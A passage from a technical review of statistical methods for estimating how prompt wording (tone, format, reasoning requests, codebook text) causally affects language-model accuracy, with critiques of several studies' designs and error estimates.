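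SCIE's results are also more convincing together than individually. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, its rewritten instructions beat the starting instruction on nine of ten tasks. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So the rewritten instructions are probably slightly better on average, whether or not the causal estimates contributed to the improvement.

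### Why more answers don't replace more wordings

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the error in an evaluation among questions, prompt variants and repeated answers. The same approach works for a wording feature. Suppose an experimenter asks N questions with V instructions that have the feature and V that lack it, and runs each combination R times. The variance of the estimated effect is

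ω²/N + 2σ_W²/V + 2σ_QW²/(NV) + 2σ_R²/(NVR).

Here ω² is the variance of the feature's effect between questions, and σ_W² is the variance in accuracy between instructions in the same group. The variance σ_QW² comes from instructions that happen to suit particular questions, and σ_R² comes from randomness in each answer. The σ_W² term shrinks only when V increases, however many questions or runs are added.

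As an invented example, suppose the feature's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and instructions in the same group vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose also that σ_QW² + σ_R² = 0.10 and that each combination is run once.

| Instructions per group | Questions | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 500 | 20,000 | 1.4 |
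| 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.1 |
| 45 | 5 | 450 | 9.4 |

With two instructions per group, even a million questions would leave the standard error at 3.0 points. The last row matches SCIE's design in size, and nearly all of its error comes from using only five questions.

If an analyst ignores the wording term, the error bars can miss more often as data accumulate, even as they narrow. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. He had language models judge the matches instead, and compared the results from one judge and one prompt with the average over three judges and five prompts. The usual 95% intervals contained that average reasonably often with 100 matches but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result of a single setup.

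The size of the wording term varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt terms made up only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth variant that didn't ask for a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to prompts, but only 4% of the variance in fluency. Messing's MMLU figures describe the error in accuracy itself, and question difficulty is the largest source of that error. Difficulty cancels when wordings are compared on the same questions, so the wording term will have a larger share of the error in that comparison.

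Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before language models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to a 1973 paper by Clark. The fallacy is to treat the particular words in an experiment as the only ones of interest while drawing conclusions about language in general. In Galeras, for example, the standard error is tiny, but each treatment is a single template, so the result is weak evidence about other ways of adding a docstring.

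Averaging repeated runs still helps reduce the error from randomness in the model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to reach significance, and by 8 for a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Randomness in the answers could easily matter at the temperature of 0.8 that Chen and colleagues used. If the model had a 50% chance of success on each of just 30 of the 300 MATH questions, the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 between runs of the same prompts, which is more than CPO's lead.

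Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. It changes the potential outcomes, and Miller shows that it can turn randomness within questions into differences between them, which more runs can't average away. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model tested, not about other wordings.

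Choosing the best prompt is harder than estimating an average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeated evaluations under varying conditions. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of the evaluations.

### Clustering, and SCIE's 450 answers

The usual formulas assume independent records. Answers to the same question, or answers produced with the same instruction, tend to rise and fall together. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

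SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over clusters of [Σ over records in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄)]² ).

When scores on related questions deviate in the same direction, the deviations add up instead of canceling out. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he clustered them by passage.

When comparing two fixed instructions, each question is a cluster. The simplest method is to average all the runs of each question under each instruction and then apply the paired formula. When estimating the effect of a wording feature, each instruction is also a cluster, because every answer produced with it has the same feature score. A mixed model can handle both kinds of cluster by estimating a separate random shift for each question and each instruction. *A validity-guided workflow for robust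 large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes code for such a model and advises researchers to always report the number of clusters.

If a feature divides SCIE's 450 answers evenly and 75% are correct, the standard error before clustering is

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 225) = 0.041, or about 4 points.

Each instruction contributed five answers. If the scores within an instruction have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 4ρ). The standard error is then 5.5 points for ρ = 0.2 and 9.1 points for ρ = 1, when each instruction is in effect one observation. The T-learner also has to separate each feature's effect from those of seven others, which adds error if the features are correlated.

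Using only five questions is the bigger problem. Every instruction was tested on the same five, so their difficulty cancels out when instructions are compared, but the feature's effect on these questions may differ from its effect on others. If specific instructions always turned one of the five answers from wrong to right and changed no others, the estimated effect would be 20 points. SCIE's largest estimates on Causal Judgement were about that size. Clustering the standard errors by question wouldn't help much either, because they are unreliable with so few clusters.

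### Overlap and balance

An estimate can have a small standard error and still be biased. In the log where users added an instruction mostly to hard questions, the raw difference of −15 points has a standard error of 2.7, so it is highly significant even though it has the wrong sign. Analysts therefore run further checks, starting with whether the groups are comparable.

An overlap plot shows the estimated propensity scores of the treated and untreated questions on one axis. Where only one group appears, there is nothing to compare it with. Large weights are also a sign of thin overlap, and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much information remains after weighting. The 500 treated questions in the log have weights of 5 and 1.25, so they carry about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. Tjandra and colleagues warn that the groups will also look alike if a poor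 propensity model misses how users chose their wording, so a plot that shows good overlap can still be misleading.

The analyst next checks covariate balance by dividing the difference between each covariate's group means by its standard deviation, and usually treats values above 0.1 as a warning. In the log, hard questions make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the standardized difference is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 before weighting and zero afterwards. A balance check on Galeras's matched pairs could have shown whether matching had paired short functions with long ones. Balance checks can't detect imbalance in anything the analyst didn't measure, such as users' skill.

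### Placebos, random causes and subsets

In a placebo test, the analyst replaces the real treatment labels with random ones and repeats the whole analysis. The estimate should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the code or the estimator has a fault. Repeating the test many times also shows whether the standard error is realistic.

Galeras's matching estimate failed this test. The estimated effect of the first treatment on similarity was −3.7 points, but the placebo effect was 298%. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, so a difference in average similarity can't exceed 100 points, and the 298% must come from an error in the calculation or the table. Even if the error is only a misplaced decimal point, a placebo effect of 2.98 points would be nearly as large as the estimate it was meant to check. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that their matching results are unstable. For stratification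 and weighting, the placebo effects on similarity were all below 0.1 points.

Passing a placebo test is weak evidence against confounding. Random labels are unrelated to the confounders, so even the raw comparison in the log would pass. A negative control, which Tjandra and colleagues also recommend, is more informative because it uses a real choice that can't have affected the outcome. Suppose users can flag a question as important, they mostly flag hard ones, and the model never sees the flag. If flagged questions still have lower accuracy after adjustment, the adjustment missed some confounding.

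Another test adds a random variable to the list of confounders, which should barely change the estimate. In Galeras, it lowered the matching estimate for the second treatment from 6.9 to 3.3 points, the value that stratification and weighting had already given. This fits the earlier explanation that chance differences in the propensity scores determined which functions were paired. Like the placebo test, this one can detect an unstable estimate but not a missing confounder.

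Re-estimating the effect on a random subset shows whether the result depends on a few records. With independent records and a simple average, an estimate from 80% of the data should typically differ from the full estimate by about half a standard error. In this check, Galeras's matching estimate for the second treatment again fell from 6.9 to 3.3. But a random subset has the same confounding as the full data, so an estimate can be stable and still be wrong. Leaving out whole groups, such as a dataset or a family of similar instructions, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues could have left out each of SCIE's five questions in turn without any extra model calls.

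### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No test on the data can rule out an unmeasured confounder, but a sensitivity analysis shows how strong one would need to be to reduce the estimate to zero. It does this by applying the earlier bias formula to a variable that nobody recorded, such as users' skill.

The adjusted estimate in the log is +7.5 points. Skill would explain all of it if skilled users were 25 percentage points more common among the treated questions and skill raised accuracy by 30 points, since 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. Difficulty, which the log did record, caused a bias of 22.5 points, so a hidden confounder one-third as strong could erase the estimated effect. The calculation can't show whether such a confounder exists, so the analyst has to judge that from knowledge of the users.

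### Testing many features

Each extra test makes at least one false finding more likely. If eight features have no effect and the tests are independent at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Picking the largest estimate also tends to overstate the effect. If none of SCIE's eight features had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 4.1 points, the largest of the eight would average 5.8 points.

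The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 60 tests in Gong and Wen's study of prompt optimizers would need a p-value below 0.0008 to pass. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is below 0.05 × k/60, and accepts the k smallest. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Gong and Wen had far more results with p < 0.05 than chance would produce, so some of the nine that failed correction may well be real, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

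Correcting for multiple tests does not remove bias, so a badly confounded association in a large log will pass any significance threshold. The correction also covers only the tests that researchers count. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out how easily researchers can try many prompts, settings and ways of parsing answers, and the count should include every attempt they discard.

### Running the chosen wordings again

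The strongest check is to choose a few wordings, specify the comparison in advance, and test those wordings on questions not used to choose them, so that luck in the selection doesn't bias the estimate. Researchers should ask every question with every wording, or assign wordings at random if they can ask each question only once, to prevent confounding by the question.

Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the 5% level, with one run per wording, it is

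n = 7.85 × Var(d) / δ².

If two wordings lead to different scores on 10% of questions, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy by asking each question with both wordings takes about 2,000 questions, or 4,000 calls. Randomly assigning one wording to each question would take about 14,700 questions at 75% accuracy, because the two wordings are no longer compared on the same questions.

SCIE and CPO both ended with a direct comparison on new questions. These comparisons are the best evidence in either paper, but the samples were too small. By Wang's rule of thumb, SCIE would have needed about 4,400 questions to detect a 1.8-point gain reliably, more than three times the size of the GSM8K test set. CPO would have needed about 16,000 to detect its lead on MATH.

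Testing a claim about clarity in general requires more than one clear instruction. In the invented example, testing 20 clear and 20 vague instructions on 500 questions gave a standard error of 1.4 points. The two groups of instructions must also differ only in clarity, and adding more questions cannot guarantee that.

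## What direct prompt experiments find

Experiments in which researchers set the wording themselves offer a check on estimates from logs and optimizer histories. If politeness changes accuracy by one point in experiments, a ten-point estimate from a log probably reflects something other than politeness.

### "Please" and "I order you"

*Prompting Science Report 1* (March 2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, is the first in a series of short reports on prompting from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs. It tests OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. The researchers asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt opens with "What is the correct answer to this question" and ends by requesting the answer in a set sentence. The second drops this formatting request. The other two open with "Please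 answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

The outcome is the share of questions a model passes, and the standard for passing can be strict or lenient. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Contrast | Model | All 100 answers right | At least 51 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the formatting request, minus without | GPT-4o | +8.6 (4.0 to 13.6) | +1.5 (−4.5 to 7.6) |
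| | GPT-4o mini | +12.1 (5.6 to 18.2) | −1.5 (−7.6 to 4.0) |
| "I order you" minus "Please" | GPT-4o | 0.0 (−4.0 to 4.0) | +4.0 (0.0 to 8.1) |
| | GPT-4o mini | +1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | −6.6 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

Requiring a model to answer a question correctly 100 times in a row magnifies small changes in accuracy. A model with a 99.9% chance of answering correctly each time meets this standard about 90% of the time, but one with a 99% chance meets it only about 37% of the time. The formatting request may therefore have made answers more consistent without making many more of them correct.

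Under the strict standard, the polite and commanding prompts scored almost the same as the prompt without a formatting request. Meincke and colleagues describe them as the baseline with different opening words, but the scores suggest that they also omitted the formatting request.

Prompt wording changed accuracy on single questions far more than it changed average accuracy. GPT-4o was right 61 points more often with "Please" on one question (49 to 70), and 63 points more often with "I order you" on another (52 to 73). These are the largest gaps among the 198 questions, but with 100 answers per prompt, chance would rarely produce a gap above 30 points. The runs used temperature 0, so two answers were probably almost equally likely on these questions, and the wording determined which one the model gave. "Please" did better on some questions and "I order you" on others, and the average hardly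 changed.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with four model families and found that adding a persona did not improve accuracy on average. Picking the best persona for each question after the fact raised accuracy significantly, but methods for predicting the best persona often did no better than choosing at random. Causal Prompt Optimization also faces the difficulty of predicting which prompt will work best for each question.

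### Rudeness, flattery and threats

*Mind Your Tone* (2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in a longer paper with the same title and found 82.6% and 82.2%, respectively. They also gave four models 570 questions from MMLU, ten times in each of seven tones. The table shows average accuracy for five of the tones.

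| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% | 78.1% |

Dobariya and Kumar report a 1.3-point gain from threats for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9. They calculated the interval from ten runs of the same questions, so it leaves out the error from sampling questions. If the two tones led to different scores on 5% of questions, including this error would widen the interval to about −0.5 to 3.1.

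The losses on the two smaller models are too large for that explanation. In a test based on questions instead of runs, Flash Lite's 10-point loss from flattery is far larger than chance would explain. But tone may not be the whole cause, because the flattering prefixes are several sentences long and the neutral prompt has no prefix. Refusals to answer threatening prompts would presumably also count as wrong answers.

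Comparing tones on one run each can easily mislead, because accuracy varies between runs with the same tone. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 570 questions ten times on GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 88.6% with flattery and 88.5% with very polite prompts, but individual very polite runs ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three models 1,446 questions from six subjects, ten times in each of three tones, and based their intervals on differences between questions. Llama 4 Scout scored 3.2 points lower in philosophy (0.9 to 5.6) and 1.9 points lower in law (0.1 to 3.8) with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points lower in philosophy (0.8 to 5.4), and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no clear effect in any subject. Across all subjects, models and pairs of tones,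 4 of 54 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about 3.

Tone effects get smaller when subjects are pooled, but 3 of the 18 pooled comparisons are significant, a larger share than among the single-subject comparisons. Cai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effects largely lose significance with pooling. Llama's loss of 1.9 points across the humanities (0.7 to 3.1) is better supported than the result for any single subject.

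### Requests to reason

The measured gain from asking a model to reason depends heavily on the baseline. For the flagship model that Ariel and colleagues tested, the gain was 2.7 points (1.5 to 3.9) over asking for the answer alone, and 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5) over an answer that the experimenters began and cut short. The 16.0-point gain is the better comparison for Kojima and colleagues' 61 points, because their baseline also left little room for reasoning.

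The choice of baseline can reverse an effect. Ariel and colleagues showed 29 open models five example questions with answers but no working before each GSM8K question. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the prompt requested a bare answer and raised it by 2.9 points when the experimenters forced one. With the request, the examples cut the share of long replies from 44% to 4%, so many models lost the reasoning that had been helping them.

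Prompts improve accuracy much less in reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before every reply. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight of these models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts. The first was minimal, the second assigned an expert persona and a step-by-step method, and the third asked for only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a set margin, found that all differences between prompts were within 2 percentage points.

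A prompt could have raised GPT-5's score by at most 1.2 points, but could have lowered it a lot. Two small models had more room to improve, scoring 57% and 63% with the minimal prompt. Their total scores still changed by at most 1.5 points, though the results were too noisy to establish equivalence. The scores probably changed little because an instruction to reply with one letter restricts the reply but not the thinking before it. When Ku switched the thinking off, accuracy fell by up to 8 points.

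Ku's results also show that a small test can mislead. On a separate set of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, and the differences among the three prompts were significant (p = 0.010). On the 1,037 questions, the model scored half a point lower with the letter-only prompt than with the minimal one.

### Information and phrasing

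A codebook tells human annotators how to sort texts into categories. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts. One separates promises from empty talk. The other two grade the level of strategic thinking in messages from a voting game and from coordination games. The models labeled 1,494 texts for promises, 493 from the voting game and 851 from the coordination games. Two human annotators had agreed on the label for every text.

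The minimal prompt describes the categories in one line. The full text adds detailed definitions and the rules of the game, plus the theory for the two strategic tasks. The table shows accuracy with the minimal prompt and then with the full text, both without worked examples. The 95% intervals are about ±2 to ±4.5 points.

| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
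| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

Çelebi and Penczynski then kept the information the same and changed its presentation. With the full text, switching from headings and bullet points to other layouts had a significant effect in 2 of 48 comparisons. With the minimal prompt, it had a significant effect in 12, and the direction varied. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point when there were no worked examples. An expert persona on its own never had a significant effect with the full text. A sentence describing the task sometimes helped GPT 5.4, by up to 3.6 points, but it also names the game, so it adds information as well as changing the presentation.

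They also added relevant explanation that increased the word count by 50% to 275% and, as a control, irrelevant text of the same length. Neither addition significantly changed GPT 5.4's accuracy.

These null results don't rule out small effects, because Çelebi and Penczynski required p < 0.001. If two prompts led to different labels on 10% of the voting-game messages, a difference smaller than about 5 points would not meet that threshold. When the prompt includes the codebook's worked examples, GPT 5.4 reaches 82–88% agreement with humans, and the other three models reach 68–87%. The paper incorrectly gives 82–88% as its headline range for all four models.

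### Why early format effects were so large

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta, by up to 76 points on some tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites this result and reports that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

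Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from scoring. For multiple-choice questions, many studies compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of reading its reply. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

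That is strong evidence about averages, but individual answers still depended on the template. Human raters checked a sample of replies, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues present the other 73% as evidence of stability, which is also a fair reading. The Wharton results also show steady averages with individual answers that varied.

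Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a fault in their own scoring. Asking five small open models to think step by step seemed to cut average accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 80% to 14%. Their program marked an answer correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy was 76%.

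Another effect they found has no such explanation so far. In two tasks that involve classifying a short text, moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of task and model, by 6 to 47 points. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-3B on news topics, from 75% to 28% (interval for the loss, 42 to 52 points). Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may continue the text instead of classifying it, but they didn't test this. On two reasoning benchmarks, moving the instruction in the same way changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

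The accuracy of newer reasoning models varies much less between prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, varied the prompt's wording, level of detail, answer format and placement of the problem on four benchmarks. Across three reasoning models, the standard deviation between prompts was 0.3 to 1.9 points after averaging eight runs per prompt.

### Testing several features at once

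A factorial experiment tests every combination of several features. For example, *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses two kinds of system prompt with four manipulative tactics, each present or absent, which makes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 prompts. Each task has 32 potential outcomes, one for each prompt. The main effect of a feature is its average effect over all settings of the others, and every answer contributes to the estimate for every feature. Changing one feature at a time would need more answers for the same precision and would miss interactions between features.

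GPT 5.4's accuracy on the voting-game messages shows a large interaction between the codebook's text and its worked examples.

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 47.4% | 84.8% |
| Full text | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Write Y(a, b) for accuracy, where a is 1 if the prompt has the full text and b is 1 if it has examples. The interaction is the effect of the text with examples minus its effect without them:

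[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] = −0.8 − 33.9 = −34.7 points.

The text and the examples explain the categories equally well, so a prompt needs only one of them. The main effect of the text is 16.6 points, the average of 33.9 without examples and −0.8 with them, which is far from the effect in either case. An observational estimate for the text would depend on how many of the logged prompts included examples.

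Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on the 164 HumanEval problems, with one answer per problem. They predicted the score for each triple combination by adding up the effects of the three features tested alone. GPT-4o mini scored below all eight predictions, by 7.6 points on average and 12.2 at worst.

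They call each shortfall a three-way interaction, but it also includes any interactions between pairs of features. It depends heavily on one measurement as well, because the prediction is

baseline + (A − baseline) + (B − baseline) + (C − baseline) = A + B + C − 2 × baseline,

where A, B and C are the accuracies with one feature each. If the baseline prompt had solved three more problems, all eight predictions would be 3.7 points lower and the average shortfall would be about half as large. The worst combination scored 73.2%, against 73.8% for the baseline, a difference of one problem. So the combined prompt did little harm, and what disappeared was the gain that the single features had seemed to promise. In GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the combinations scored slightly better than predicted on average.

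*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) analyses such data by regressing the score on a 0-or-1 indicator for each component. Like a linear S-learner, such a regression needs interaction terms to detect these effects.

A full factorial design becomes too large with many components. Fifteen optional components make 32,768 prompts. *TCARD* (2026) limits each prompt to three of the fifteen, which leaves 455, and chooses 21 of those so that the components are nearly balanced. Testing these on 200 questions takes 4,200 calls. But 21 prompts can't separate the 105 possible pairwise interactions, so a design like this is best for finding promising components to test again.

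### Other questions and other models

An average effect carries over to a new set of questions if the set contains the same kinds of question and the effect within each kind stays the same. The analyst then reweights the group effects:

ATE(new) = Σₓ CATE(x) · P(x in the new set).

In Cai and colleagues' results for Llama 4 Scout, for example, very rude prompts lowered accuracy by 3.22 points on 311 philosophy questions and 1.93 points on 500 law questions, and had no effect on 204 history questions. The pooled drop of 1.94 points weights each subject by its number of questions. Weighting the subjects equally would give 1.72 points.

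No such formula covers a change of model, and the evidence that effects carry over from one model to another is poor. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), an expert system prompt raised the accuracy of the vision-language model InternVL 8B on visual puzzles by 12.7 points but lowered that of the 2B version by 20.3 points.

Optimized prompts transfer between models a little better. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for solving chess puzzles between models, and accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases and fell in 16. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and found generally smaller gains, with a few losses, on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts taken from other models on 400 difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

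Supplying information the model lacks seems to be the treatment whose effect transfers best. In Çelebi and Penczynski's strategic tasks, the full codebook text helped all four models, by 16 to 34 points. But the effect didn't carry over to promises, where it ranged from −4 to +3 points, probably because the models already knew what a promise is. Similarly, a request to reason helped GPT-3 a great deal but adds almost nothing for a model that already reasons before every reply. Before applying an old result to a new model, an analyst should therefore ask what the wording supplied and whether the new model already has it.

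### Running the experiment or adjusting the log

Comparing two wordings on questions with known answers usually takes less effort with an experiment than with careful adjustment of logged data. In the log where users added an instruction mostly to hard questions, the adjusted estimate of 7.5 points from 1,000 records has a standard error of 3.1 points. Rerunning those questions with both wordings takes 2,000 calls and, if the wordings score differently on 10% of questions, reduces the standard error to about 1 point. Reaching the same precision from the log would take about 10,000 records, and unmeasured confounding could still bias the estimate.

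A rerun takes more work if a person has to rate every answer, because it needs 2,000 new ratings, while the logged answers already have ratings. An analyst who has to rely on the log can still check the estimate against experiments, which mostly find average effects of less than 3 points for tone, persona or layout on recent large models. An estimate several times larger, such as the 21 points that SCIE attributed to clarity on one task, suggests that the wording also added information, changed how much the model reasoned or affected the scoring, or that the estimate is mostly noise.

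## What an average effect says about why a model answers as it does

A sound ATE supports the claim that replacing the control wording with the treatment wording changes this model's accuracy by a given number of points, on average, over a stated set of questions. That may be all a company needs to choose a prompt. Several studies also use average effects to explain why a model answers as it does, but an average is much weaker evidence for that because it doesn't show which answers changed or how the wording changed them.

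### Averages and single answers

A zero ATE is consistent with equal shares of rescued and spoiled answers, say 15% each, and a positive ATE allows almost as wide a range of combinations. Suppose accuracy is 60% with the control and 70% with the treatment. The treatment wording may have rescued 10% of questions and spoiled none, or rescued 40% and spoiled 30%. The chance that a correct answer picked from the treatment runs would have been wrong without that wording could therefore be anything from 10/70 to 40/70, or 14% to 57%.

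Asking every question both ways narrows this down, and often shows that many answers change. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 122 questions that require combining facts, using three prompts. One asked for reasoning and a tagged answer, one asked for the tagged answer alone, and one gave no format instructions. The model gave the same final answer under all three prompts for only 24 questions. With the first prompt, it answered just 26% of the 122 questions correctly, so many of the changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

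Even when a wording reliably changes an answer, the two runs only show that it made a difference. They don't show how.

### The same effect from different mechanisms

Suppose a scoring program can read an answer only if it is on its own line, and marks every other reply wrong. An analyst asks a model 400 questions with and without the instruction "Put your answer on the last line."

| | Without the instruction | With it |
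|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 320 (80%) | 380 (95%) |
| Correct among the readable | 240 (75%) | 285 (75%) |
| Scored correct, out of 400 | 60% | 71.25% |

The ATE is 11.25 points, although there is no sign of better reasoning. An instruction that left the share of readable answers at 80% but raised accuracy among them to 89% would have the same ATE. That instruction would help everyone, including people who read the replies themselves and gain nothing from the first instruction. The first kind of effect is common enough that Hua and colleagues attribute much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies to strict answer matching.

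Reporting readability alongside accuracy is a sensible precaution. *Intention Collapse* (2026) does this for multiple-choice tests, giving the share of replies that end in a single valid option. But comparing accuracy among only the readable answers in the table can mislead. The instruction made 60 more answers readable, and these may come from harder questions. Suppose only 21 of the 60 are correct, and the original 320 all stayed readable. Then 264 of those 320 would be correct with the instruction, compared with 240 without it. Accuracy on them would have risen by 7.5 points, even though accuracy among all readable answers stayed at 75%. If 54 of the 60 were correct instead, accuracy on the original 320 would have fallen, and the overall figure would still be 75%.

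Readability is a mediator, and the instruction affects which answers count as readable. The two groups of readable answers therefore come from different sets of questions, even though every question got both prompts. The analyst can avoid this mismatch by comparing only the questions whose answers were readable under both prompts, or by scoring every answer in a way that doesn't depend on its layout.

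*The Format Tax* (2026) took the second approach with six open models. Accuracy was 61.5% with no format request and 57.3% when the models had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. Software that forces valid output raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell to 55.7%. Correct answers counted even when the format was invalid, so unreadable answers are unlikely to explain the loss of 4 to 6 points.

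### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that doesn't. Let M(t) be the value of the mediator under wording t, here whether the program can read the answer. Let Y(t, m) be the score under wording t if something set the mediator to m. Then

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))],

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))],

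indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The total effect is the ATE. The direct effect is the effect of changing the wording while keeping readability as it was under the control. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the control wording but giving each answer the readability it would have had under the treatment. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains that a small direct effect means most of the influence passes through the mediator, which here is readability.

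The table is consistent with both of these cases. If the instruction changed only the layout of the replies, its indirect effect is 11.25 points and its direct effect is zero. If 21 of the 60 newly readable answers are correct, the direct effect is 24/400, or 6 points. The indirect effect is then 21/400, or 5.25 points, provided those 60 answers would have been equally good in the old layout.

Randomising the wording identifies its total effect on the score, but not how much of that effect comes through the readability of the replies, because nobody randomised readability. Hard questions may produce both untidy replies and wrong answers, which confounds the relation between readability and the score. An experimenter can learn more by setting readability directly, for example by copying the final answer out of every untidy reply by hand.

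The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, although *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the total as their sum. Suppose an instruction raises readability from 80% to 95% and also raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, whatever the layout. The total effect is 16 points, the direct effect is 4 and the indirect effect is 11.25. The remaining 0.75 points come from answers that are both newly readable and newly correct.

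### What SCIE and Galeras explain

Wang and colleagues present interpretability as one of SCIE's main advantages. In the interpretability column of their table comparing it with OPRO, the rival optimizer, OPRO's entry is blank and SCIE's cites a passage in which a language model justifies the new instruction for GSM8K. According to that passage, the instruction stresses clarity because clarity "has the highest positive effect".

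This passage restates an estimate about a label. The model that wrote it was given the estimated effects, but no record of how the answering model computed its answers. The two may not even be the same model, since Wang and colleagues prefer a stronger one, such as GPT-4o, for SCIE's own steps. The passage also doesn't identify which change in the text mattered, because the label "clarity" covers many different changes.

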